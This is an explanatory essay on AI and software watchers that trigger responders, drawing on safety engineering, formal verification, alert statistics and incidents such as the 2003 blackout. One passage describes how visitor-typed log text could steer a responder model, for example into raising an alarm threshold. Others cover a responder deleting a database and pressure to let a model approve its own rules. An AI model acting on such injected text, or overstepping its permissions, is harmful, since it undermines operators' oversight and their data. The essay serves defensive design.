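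Take a cart that is heading for a wall. The simple controller does nothing but brake, which slows the cart at a rate b. The complex controller can do anything, including speeding up at a rate of at most p. The safety check runs every T seconds and reads the speed v and the distance to the wall d. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if

d ≥ vT + ½pT² + (v + pT)²/2b

The first two terms are the distance the cart will cover before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. By then its speed will be v + pT, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. If d is smaller than the sum of these terms, the check switches to the brakes at once.

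At 20 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the cart needs 40 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the check runs ten times a second, the switch has to come at about 43.2 metres. With one check per second, the switch has to come at 74.4 metres, so the complex controller loses control much earlier when checks are less frequent.

The brakes always have enough room when they take over, because the previous check made sure of it. The safety proof consists of this argument and the requirement that the cart has room to stop when the system starts. For more complicated machines, engineers often define the recovery region with a Lyapunov function for the simple controller. They choose a level such that every state below it is within the machine's limits. The function's value decreases while the simple controller is in charge, so a machine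 that starts below the level stays there.

The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller except the limit on acceleration. The controller could be a language model or a person, and it could be badly wrong. But if the motor can exceed that limit, for example by accelerating at 6 metres per second squared, the proof no longer applies.

In the split design, by contrast, the simple part runs all the time and starts the complex one. A responder can still use the same protection while it works. When it changes the server's settings, for example, a script could make a test booking every minute and restore the last working settings after two failures. This only works for changes the script can reverse. If the responder deletes the only copy of the bookings, the script can't restore them, so a deletion has to be checked before it happens.

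### An aircraft that pulls up by itself

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is structured much like Simplex, with the pilot as the complex part. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground, and it starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A system that acted earlier would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

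The recovery doesn't need the pilot to be awake. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness from acceleration and survived because the system took over. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, gives the timing of one such rescue. The aircraft was at 12,320 feet when an instructor first called on the student to recover. Less than four seconds later, as the instructor made a third call, it was at 8,760 feet and flying at 652 knots, and Auto GCAS pulled it up.

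An Air Force account on DefenceTalk counts 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 in which a pilot flew a working F-16 into the ground, and 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older than the other. AFRL also claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The rescue counts can't confirm that figure because they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries it started needlessly.

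Still, this watcher can take control of a fighter, and the Air Force thought well enough of it to add it to the F-35 in 2019. Its code may not be simple, since AFRL describes the algorithms as complex and the map is a large input. The record is better evidence for the value of narrow authority than of simple code, because the system can only perform one brief manoeuvre.

### What a full proof costs

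An operating system's kernel runs with full control of the hardware, so any mistake in it can do unlimited damage. This makes it a good test of whether keeping code small makes up for giving it so much authority. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe seL4, a kernel that they kept as small as possible and then proved correct. The proof shows that the program does exactly what its specification describes, and a computer has checked every step.

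According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code. Klein and colleagues calculate that building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and the researchers expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

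Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to other hardware had already uncovered. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places that someone forgot to update, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The code had fewer than 10,000 lines, was written by experts and was already in use. Its small size made it feasible to find the mistakes but did not prevent them.

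Every change to the program also means repairing the proof. One small new function took a day to design and write, and its proof took about a week. A larger set of features took several months to build and one and a half to two years of labour to verify. An operator who revises a watcher's thresholds every few months couldn't keep up with this much proof work, and would do better to keep the thresholds in a separate list and prove that the program works for any list. That proof wouldn't show whether the thresholds are sensible.

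The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite more than a decade of continuous use. In the same period, small defects turned up in every kind of unverified code, including the kernel's startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware. This is the project's account of its own work, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proof made a difference.

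Language models may reduce the work of writing proofs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for seL4, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of 340. A proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt, so a wrong proof only wastes time. As in the sorting example, a more reliable component checks the output of a complex one. But the model didn't have to decide what was worth proving, because people had already stated the theorems, and it was also given the relevant definitions and earlier results.

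### Proving that a repair loop gets there

A proof that a watcher is correct should also show that it eventually does its job. In *Anvil* (2024), Sun, Ma and colleagues proved this for three Kubernetes controllers. The controllers manage ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers; RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs; and FluentBit, which collects logs.

A typical fault in such a controller appears when it crashes partway through its work. Suppose it has to create a network service, then a settings file, then the servers. It creates the service and crashes. After restarting, it finds that the service exists and skips the settings file, because the programmer assumed that the two always appear together. The file will stay missing however many times the loop runs.

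The property that rules this out is, for every description d of a desired state,

□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

Here □ means "from now on, always" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". If the operator's desired state is d and never changes again, the actual state will eventually match d and keep matching it. The outer □ makes this hold from any moment, whatever happened before.

Controllers can't do this if they crash at every step, so Sun and colleagues assume that crashes and failed requests can happen any number of times but eventually stop. The property also sets no time limit, so a controller that repaired the booking server after a week would satisfy it, even though the response deadline is five minutes. In tests, a single pass of a verified controller took at most 725 milliseconds, but the proof doesn't cover this timing. The operator still has to work out how often to check.

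The proofs took far less work than seL4's. Each controller took one person about two and a half months to write and verify, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. Verification also exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed, some of them in the widely used controllers that served as models. One fault gave the same name to network services belonging to different RabbitMQ installations. Although the controller did no learning or planning, it would then set the service up for one installation, change it for the other, and keep switching between them indefinitely.

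About 1,850 tests of the finished controllers found one bug, which came from a gap in the researchers' description of how ZooKeeper responds to requests. The proof relied on this unverified description, which left out what happens when ZooKeeper is misconfigured. The three controllers total 3,940 lines of code, but their proofs rely on about 10,100 unverified lines, most of them in the general framework. Anvil also can't rule out conflicts with unverified controllers on the same system.

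Unverified controllers have a poor record. *Sieve*, the testing tool in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022), found 46 serious bugs in ten popular ones. *Garen* (2026) analyses 51 bugs in which controllers had an inconsistent view of the system, and reports that many remain unresolved, partly because developers reject fixes that would slow the software down or break older versions. A hand-written loop with no learned parts can still have bugs that are hard to see. Mistakes are easier to see in a rule with six cases, and most of what the booking site needs from its watcher is closer to such a rule than to a controller.

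### From a safe watcher to a safe system

None of this makes the whole system safe. Suppose the operator has proved the disk alert correct, and the alert starts a responder with administrator access. The responder misunderstands its task and deletes the booking database. The proof is still valid, because it only covers when the responder starts. The responder's permissions and time limit determine what it can do after that.

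The seL4 project's proofs likewise guarantee security only if someone sets the system up correctly. For example, components that should be isolated must not have permission to write to each other's data. For some versions, the project offers a program that configures the system from a written description of who may use what, with a proof that the result matches the description. On the booking site, the dispatcher's table serves as that description, and someone still has to write it correctly.

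The watcher's messages matter as well. If it can only name one of three duties on one of five machines, it has 15 possible messages, or just under four bits. An attacker who completely controlled its readings could choose only which of those messages it sends and when. Now suppose an engineer tries to help by attaching the last twenty lines of the server's log to each alert. This adds one line to the watcher, which still can't plan anything. But the log records the page addresses that visitors request, and a visitor can type anything into an address, so a stranger can now send text to a capable model through the watcher.

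Keeping the message short closes only this route. A responder that investigates a crash has to read the log anyway, so the operator should expect somebody to mislead it eventually. One precaution is to let the model that reads the log choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as restarting the server, restoring the previous settings or calling a person, and have a script carry out the choice. A misled responder can then do no worse than pick the wrong action. The drawback is that it can't make a repair that isn't on the list, even when the log makes the repair obvious.

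Information can also travel from the responder back to the watcher, even if the responder can't edit any triggers. A responder that can write to the disk can fill it, and a full disk starts another responder. In the graph of triggers, this is an arrow that passes through the disk. The operator can remove this arrow by letting the clean-up responder delete files but not create them, or keep it and limit the number of clean-ups per day.

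With these limits on both sides, a faulty watcher can start a restricted task at the wrong time or fail to start one. A needless clean-up costs a dollar or two, but a missed crash can leave the site down all night.

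## What a simple watcher misses, and the pressure to make it smarter

A crash changes what the watcher reads, but suppose a faulty update makes the booking site offer every room at last year's prices. The server still answers each check within a second, so the count of unanswered checks stays at 0 and no responder starts, even though the hotel chain could lose more money that night than it would from an hour of downtime.

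### Two states with one reading

The watcher decides whether to start a responder by applying a fixed rule to its reading. If two states of the world produce the same reading, it makes the same decision in both, however different they are. The reading is "answered" whether the prices are right or wrong, so a rule that started a responder when the prices were wrong would also start one at every check on a normal day.

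This holds for any f, including a language model that receives only the word "answered". A smarter judge helps only if the readings differ and the present rule ignores the difference. To catch wrong prices, the operator needs a different kind of reading. For example, the watcher could search for one specific room every five minutes and compare the price on the page with the price list. Past readings can also separate two states that have the same latest reading. A rule that keeps an hour of readings can distinguish a disk that has been 79% full for a month from one that rose from 60% to 79% in the past hour.

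Each added reading covers a fault that somebody thought of. The price check would miss a fault that sends booking confirmations to the wrong guests.

Security logs can contain identical readings for an attack and for harmless activity. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. For each of the 225 alerts caused by the attack, they searched for a log line from harmless activity that was the same except for its time and process number. Three alerts had such a match, and the best system in the study missed all three. That system could also search the surrounding activity, so in principle it had other ways to tell the attack from the harmless activity.

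### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), stated a related limit on anything that regulates something else. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the reasoning. A regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results, so at least one of them is wrong. To block every disturbance completely, it needs at least as many different reactions as there are disturbances. If variety is the number of possibilities, measured in bits, then

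V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's reactions. K is the variety that the system absorbs passively, through what Ashby's followers call buffering. V(E) is the variety that remains in what the regulator should keep constant. Perfect regulation would reduce V(E) to zero.

Suppose eight kinds of fault can affect the booking site and each needs a different repair. That is 3 bits of variety. A watcher that can only restart the server or do nothing has 1 bit. Without buffering, at least 2 bits remain, so the eight faults still lead to at least four different outcomes, at most one of which is a working site. A responder that can make all eight repairs has the 3 bits it needs.

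The responder can only use its repairs while it is running. If three of the eight faults don't affect the health check, the system does nothing about them, whatever the responder could have done. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* includes a second interpretation that fits this case, in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible. Once the responder has started, it can collect more information from the logs and choose a repair, so the watcher only has to detect that something is wrong.

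Simple regulators often work better than the law suggests. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. Restarting a server is also crude but useful, since it clears stuck processes, leaked memory and broken connections without anyone having to tell them apart. Buffers such as a spare server or a larger disk also help, by making the site more tolerant of faults without a smarter watcher.

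### A year of alarms

The price check will sometimes be wrong as well, as it may be when a manager changes a price a minute before the price list updates. At one check every five minutes, the watcher makes 105,120 checks a year. Suppose 12 real deviations occur in that time, each present at one check, and the rule detects 90% of them. Suppose it also raises a false alarm at 0.1% of the other checks.

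The rule then catches 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 real deviations and raises 0.001 × 105,108 ≈ 105 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false because healthy checks outnumber deviations by almost 9,000 to one. This happens even though the rule is right on 99.9% of healthy checks.

"False-alarm rate" can mean either the 0.1% of healthy checks that raise an alarm or the 91% of alarms that turn out to be false, and studies use both. *CORTEX* (2025) cites false-positive rates approaching 99% among the tens of thousands of alerts a company's security staff may get in a day, as well as industry reports of 40–45%. These are shares of alerts, so a detector with such rates could still be right about almost every harmless event it processes.

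A language model could review the price check's alarms, which come about twice a week, and discard most of the false ones. But it can't catch the 1.2 deviations that the rule missed, because they raised no alarm. If the rule detects a share p of the deviations and the model keeps a share q of those, together they detect p × q, which is never more than p. Adding a reviewer without changing the rule can therefore reduce false alarms but not misses.

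### Who revises the triggers

As with the disk alert, somebody did most of the judging for the price check beforehand, by choosing which room to search for and how large a price difference should count as a fault. According to *CodeAD* (2025), many large cloud companies still look for faults in their logs with rules that engineers write by hand. The engineers start with patterns they know from experience, such as "OutOfMemory" or "timeout", and add conditions when incidents reveal new patterns. This work lasts as long as the service keeps changing, so keeping the rules suited to the site is itself a maintenance goal.

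People who know the business have an advantage in this work because they know, for instance, that the low prices in November are a sale. But they tend to revise a rule after it has failed, so the first fault of each kind gets through, and they may put off the work when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

A scheduled AI review can do the same work as a bounded task. On a set date each month, a model starts, reads about recent incidents, guests' complaints and changes to the site, and proposes new rules. *CodeAD* proposes something similar for logs, where a language model writes detection rules as code. The watcher can stay simple, and a person can read each rule before it takes effect. The reviewer can also run a proposed rule on last year's stored readings to count the alarms it would have raised and the known incidents it would have caught. But if nobody noticed a fault last year, the records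 show a healthy period, and a rule that would have caught the fault appears to have raised a false alarm.

The responder that has just repaired a fault is often best able to identify which reading would have revealed it sooner. But letting it edit the rule carries the same risks as letting any run change its own trigger. After five false alarms in a week, a responder could reasonably raise the threshold, which may hide the next real fault. Someone who can put text into the logs could also suggest that edit. The responder should therefore only propose the change, and the monthly review or a person should decide whether to make it.

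Some detectors revise themselves by learning what is normal from past readings. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) points out that such a detector works well only as long as the patterns it has learned remain relevant. It may also learn to treat a slowly growing fault as normal, without anyone approving the change.

### Language models on watch

Having a model do the judging could mean fewer misses and less rule-writing, and cost is less of an obstacle as models get cheaper. OpenClaw's agent wake-up already works this way for inboxes. It is less clear how well models perform in this role.

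Henshaw and Karmakar built a small test network and created 75 scenarios of people and programs logging in, 51 of them suspicious. They compared three language models with the rules of Wazuh, an open-source security monitor, and with a statistical detector from OpenSearch that flags departures from past behaviour.

| Watcher | Suspicious scenarios missed, of 51 | False alarms, of 24 normal scenarios |
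|---|---|---|
| Wazuh rules | 35 | 1 |
| OpenSearch detector | 38 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35 | 0 |

GPT-OSS did badly because 53 of its 75 answers broke the required format. It classified 21 of the other 22 correctly.

The best model missed far less than Wazuh's rules did, but it had an easier job because people had already done part of the sensing. The models received a written description of each scenario and a list of seven warning signs, such as activity that never pauses for sleep, while Wazuh had to work from the events themselves.

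The false-alarm figures come from too few cases to show how a model would do on constant watch. Two false alarms in 24 cases is a rate of 8.3%, at which the price check would raise about 24 false alarms a day. Even a model with no false alarms in 24 cases could plausibly have a true rate of up to about 12%. Being reasonably confident of a rate below 0.1% would take around 3,000 normal cases with no false alarms.

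The saving in rule-writing is easier to show. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of real anomalies found with the share of alarms that are real. With 1% of the labelled examples, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on one set of logs and a conventional method scored 71.3%. Smaller models trained for the task overtook the general-purpose ones once about a quarter of the labels were available. General-purpose models therefore help most when an operator has few past faults to learn from, as most small sites do.

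Cost depends mainly on how often the model has to make a judgment. *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* reports that GPT-4 costs $8.40 per 1,000 judgments and takes 890 milliseconds for each, while the conventional method takes 0.3 milliseconds and costs almost nothing. At one judgment every five minutes, GPT-4 would cost about $880 a year, which a hotel chain could afford. Reading every log line would cost far more. *CodeAD* cites an estimate of $60,000 for GPT-4 to process an hour of a large system's logs, about 200 million lines. These figures are for an older model, and cheaper ones can already do some of this work. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, a small open model with 9 billion parameters matched GPT-4.1 on a sample of 300 alerts.

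Deciding when to act without a request has proved harder than classifying logins. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, compared nine kinds of trigger for an assistant that follows a user's activity on a computer and offers help. They measured the chance that a trigger ranks a moment when the user needed help above another moment, so guessing scores 0.5. A hand-written rule scored 0.585, the best language model 0.668, and a small model that represents activity as a graph of events, files and applications 0.738. The rule did no better than guessing at recognizing moments when any suggestion would have been unwelcome, and the graph model reached only 0.639.

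The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, compared with 40 to 3,927 milliseconds for the language models. The language models also use computing time on events where they stay silent. A small trained model like this can't write instructions or use tools, so it avoids some of the dangers of a language model on permanent watch. But nobody can check its response to every case in a table, as the operator could with the restart rule.

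Language models in this role often interrupt too much. In *PRISM* (2026), more than half of the suggestions from existing assistants, including one that used GPT-4o, were false alarms. PRISM's own system reduced this to about 23% by sending only borderline cases to a slower round of reasoning. But according to *ProActor* (2026), a false-trigger rate near zero often means a model has almost stopped proposing actions.

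### A cheap filter in front of a model

Since most of the time nothing has happened, an obvious compromise is to let simple code watch all the time and call the model only when something changes. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested this on imitation websites with 100 monitoring tasks, such as applying for a job once a suitable advertisement appeared. One version of the agent checked the page repeatedly, choosing how long to sleep between checks. The other had a tool that compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and passed only new changes to the model, which then judged whether the condition was met.

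With GPT-5.4 and tasks of up to 40 minutes, the agent with the change detector completed 69 tasks at a median cost of $0.48 each, while the agent that slept completed 56 at $4.65 each. The sleeping agent reacted faster, in a median of 39 seconds against 55, but often gave up too early. The ten-minute version included 20 tasks in which the awaited event never came. The sleeping agent correctly kept watching in 70% of them, and the agent with the change detector did so in 95%.

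The change detector did worse on tasks in which the agent had to look for the information, such as by opening each conversation to find an attachment. On the ten-minute tasks of this kind, GPT-5.4 succeeded 50% of the time with the detector and 60% without it, and the two other models also succeeded less often with it. This is probably because the page on the screen can look the same before and after the attachment arrives, which leaves the detector no change to report.

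In security work, a rule usually raises an alert and someone then decides whether to dismiss it or pass it on for investigation. Tsegai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 make that decision, using five common ways of organizing a model's searches and reasoning. On 1,247 alerts, the best of the five missed 40.4% of those that came from the attack, and the worst missed 70.2%. The model often treated an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless. Asking it to review its own work made its decisions worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

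The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one model collects evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal, and a third decides. AIDA requires more evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.02 to $0.11 for the five earlier methods. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the first model collects evidence. On the sample of 300 alerts, that model alone had an F1 score of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, and the difference could be due to chance.

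A much simpler filter would have done even better on these alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules for web server errors, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The hard part is again choosing the filter, because somebody would have had to know beforehand which rules to pass on, and on another network a few broken links might set off the same rules all day.

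Other studies of models as a second stage are more favourable, though some are small. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly. On a second set it dismissed all 30 false alerts but caught only four of the five real attacks. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which covers programs that search source code for mistakes, the best method removed 94–98% of false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. The methods tested took between 2 and 110 seconds per alarm, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for a person. *KRONE* (2026) finds that detection in logs remains strong when a language model processes only a small fraction of them.

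A second stage also makes it practical to make the first more sensitive. Suppose the operator sets the price check to react to smaller differences, so that it catches 99% of deviations but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. That would mean about three alarms a day, which is too many for a person but few for a model. The table applies AIDA's error rates and cost to the price check.

| Design | Deviations caught, of 12 | False alarms that reach a person | Yearly cost of the model |
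|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule only | 10.8 | 105 | None |
| Original rule, then model | 10.5 | 1 | $13 |
| Looser rule, then model | 11.5 | 12 | $116 |
| Model on every check | 11.6 | 1,234 | About $11,500 |

The looser rule, with a model checking what it flags, catches almost as many deviations as a model on every check, with about a hundredth of the false alarms and cost. These numbers are only illustrative. AIDA's error rates come from security alerts that a rule had already selected, and a model might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary healthy checks. Loosening a threshold also doesn't help catch a deviation that doesn't change the reading, such as a wrong price on a room the watcher never searches for.

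### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a filter and a model together do the job well, an operator may be tempted to give the model more to do. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use tool AIs generally face this temptation. A model that reviews alarms and reports to a person is a tool AI in his sense, because it only produces answers for people to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself.

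His economic argument is that people slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast. As the program improves, the gain from removing the person grows. On the booking site, the pressure to remove people applies to the dispatcher as well as the watcher. The dispatcher's table has no row for wrong prices, so the first such alarm waits for someone to wake up and read it. A model could choose a responder in seconds. The operator could limit the model to the existing rows, but it would handle more faults if it could also create new permissions, so the operator would be under the same pressure to allow that.

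Gwern also argues that agents become better at understanding because they can choose what to examine and how long to think about it. A watcher that can open the booking page after an odd reading will judge some cases better than one limited to a fixed reading. The alert study only partly supports this argument, since the method that adapted each search to the previous results did worse than one that made a few searches and answered at once. More freedom to search apparently helps only if the model also stops when it has found enough.

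Gwern argues that an agent should do at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose to do nothing. He adds that it needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The assistants in *PRISM* evidently hadn't learned this, since more than half of their suggestions were unwanted. So an agent on watch may be worse than a tool for now, although better training could change that.

The blogger Bayesian Investor, who is sympathetic to Drexler's picture of bounded services, agrees that the cost of human supervision will tempt people to make systems more like agents. He compares it to running a pizza company, where an owner can control every policy with a few hundred employees but has to delegate with thousands. But he doubts that speed requires an agent with broad goals. A trading program could do all its learning and make all its strategic decisions before anyone switches it on, then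 only react to patterns in numbers. Separate systems could improve it between uses. Having a model write the watcher's rules once a month works the same way, because the careful thinking happens beforehand and the part that runs all night is fixed.

He doesn't expect such arrangements to last indefinitely. In chess, teams of people and computers did well for about a decade, until the people made such a large share of the mistakes that they became a liability. He thinks services on Drexler's model could reach human level anywhere from months to a decade before AI systems with broad goals do. If rule-writing follows the same course as chess, the person who approves the monthly revision may eventually be the weakest part of the booking site's upkeep, and the operator will have a good commercial reason to let the model approve its own rules.

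## How the watcher itself fails, and what can check it

The watcher's rules are no use if it has stopped running. The operator of the booking site gets no alerts when the watcher has failed, but also gets none when all is well, so they may learn of the failure only when the server goes down and a guest phones to complain. Triggered systems are especially prone to this kind of unnoticed failure because they are normally silent.

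A long silence is stronger evidence that the watcher has stopped working if it normally raises alarms often. Suppose the site averages 12 deviations a year at random times, a working watcher catches them all without any false alarms, and the operator initially sees a 1% chance that the watcher has stopped working. A working watcher would go three months without an alarm about 5% of the time, while one that has stopped would never raise an alarm. By Bayes' rule, three silent months raise the probability that it has stopped to about 17%, and six raise it to about 80%.

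The price check raises about two false alarms a week, so its silence would arouse suspicion much sooner. When it is working, it goes two weeks without an alarm only about 1% of the time. The fewer false alarms a watcher raises, the harder it is to notice that it has stopped working. A model that discards false alarms before anyone sees them also removes this evidence that the watcher is working, unless the operator keeps a count of the alarms the model received.

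### The alarm software before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. Part of the cause was the failure of alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The software was supposed to alert operators when a line or other equipment developed a problem. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14.

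The alarm process had stalled while handling one event. It kept running without finishing, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its buffer. At 14:41 its server failed and a backup took over automatically, but the stalled process moved over intact, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the company's computer staff, who set to work without telling the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server. Diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff first learned of the alarm failure from an operator at 15:42.

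By then, three major lines had touched overgrown trees and shut off, each shutdown pushing more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's sensors had worked throughout, and its system was still sending accurate readings to neighbouring companies. When one of these companies phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own tools showed nothing. For part of the afternoon, paper charts in the control room had also stopped following the grid and drawn flat lines at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

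Of the seven functions of keeping watch, only judging failed, and nothing was checking the watcher. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that engineers can set up an alarm system to signal its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature.

A simpler program might well have avoided the fault. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes it as a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes use the same data at an unlucky moment. Both could write to one data structure at once, within a window of milliseconds, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The team took about eight weeks to find the error in about a million lines of code, and could reproduce it only by deliberately slowing the program down. The booking site's restart rule has six cases and runs in a single process, so it can't have this kind of error,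 but a power grid needs far more than six cases. A small separate program that checked whether alarms were still getting through would have cost much less than a simpler alarm system, and could have alerted the operators before the first of the three lines failed.

The manufacturer, GE Energy, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering this bug. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one per million hours. A hundred copies, roughly one for each of GE's customers, run for a total of 876,000 hours a year, so at that rate they would average almost one failure a year.

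In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organizations and rejects the failed alarm processor as an explanation. The two accounts are compatible, because someone had decided to run the grid without a check on the alarms.

### An expired certificate at Equifax

Renewing certificates is the easiest of the booking site's three duties, yet Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, failed to renew one for a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. Without a valid certificate, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. Attackers broke in on 13 May 2017. Over the next 76 days they sent about 9,000 queries to Equifax's databases and stole personal information on at least 145.5 million people.

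Official reports differ on how long the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic. *Data Protection* (2018), from GAO, Congress's audit agency, says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, citing Equifax officials. A House Oversight Committee staff report (2018) gives 19 months. Counting to the end of the attack instead of its start would add only two and a half months to GAO's figure, so that doesn't explain the difference. By either account, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the attack until the day Equifax discovered it.

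An administrator found the problem on 29 July during routine equipment checks. After the new certificate was installed and inspection restarted, the administrator recognized signs of an intrusion. Equifax began blocking the attackers' addresses and took the affected website offline the next day. Sensing had failed, but the remaining steps worked as soon as there was something to examine.

A simple check beside the device might have helped, such as a nightly cron job that reads the expiry date and sends a message, as on the booking site, though somebody would still have had to act on the message. Making the device itself simpler would not have helped. Equifax had allowed over 300 certificates to expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains (House Oversight Committee, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*, 2018). A watcher has its own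 certificates, disks and passwords, so it adds to the upkeep it is supposed to automate. An operator listing a site's duties can easily leave out the watcher's upkeep.

### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery deployed to intercept Scuds had not engaged this one. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock.

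After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and searched only that area, called the range gate. An object found there counted as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since startup and then converted into a 24-bit number. The conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, so after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the time was off by about a third of a second.

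| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the shift was large enough for the radar to miss a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection, so the error had seldom had time to grow.

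Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

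Timekeeping failed first, which pointed the radar at the wrong place and made the sensing fail. Less code would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in one step of arithmetic. A test soon after startup would have missed it, because the error starts at zero.

A limit on running time would have worked. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A 90-second restart every eight hours would have put the battery out of action for 0.3% of the time. Without restarts, the battery couldn't track a Scud for roughly the last 80 of its 100 hours. The split design limits how long each responder runs but lets the watcher run indefinitely, so small errors can build up in the watcher. Regular restarts would give it some of the protection the responders have.

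A restart helps only if it clears the fault. At FirstEnergy, the alarm process stayed stalled after it moved to another server because its state moved with it, and the restart at 15:08 didn't clear it either. FirstEnergy and GE later concluded that only a "cold reboot" of the whole system would have worked. The computer staff and operators had discussed one during the emergency but decided against it. One reason was that they would have had even fewer tools until it finished, which is why it is safer to restart a watcher on a quiet day.

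### How often to test

An operator can find a silent failure by testing the watcher, for example by stopping a spare server on purpose and seeing whether the alarm arrives. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which the watcher fails without anyone noticing, and T the time between tests. If λT is small, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the watcher stays dead for half of it. The average share of time for which it is dead, called its unavailability, is therefore about

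λT × ½ = λT/2

Suppose the watcher fails silently once in 50 years on average, so λ is 0.02 a year, and the site has 12 deviations a year.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Deviations missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 0.12 |
| A month | 0.08% | 0.01 |
| A day | 0.003% | 0.0003 |

The operator can expect to miss one deviation in about eight years with yearly tests, and one in a hundred years with monthly tests.

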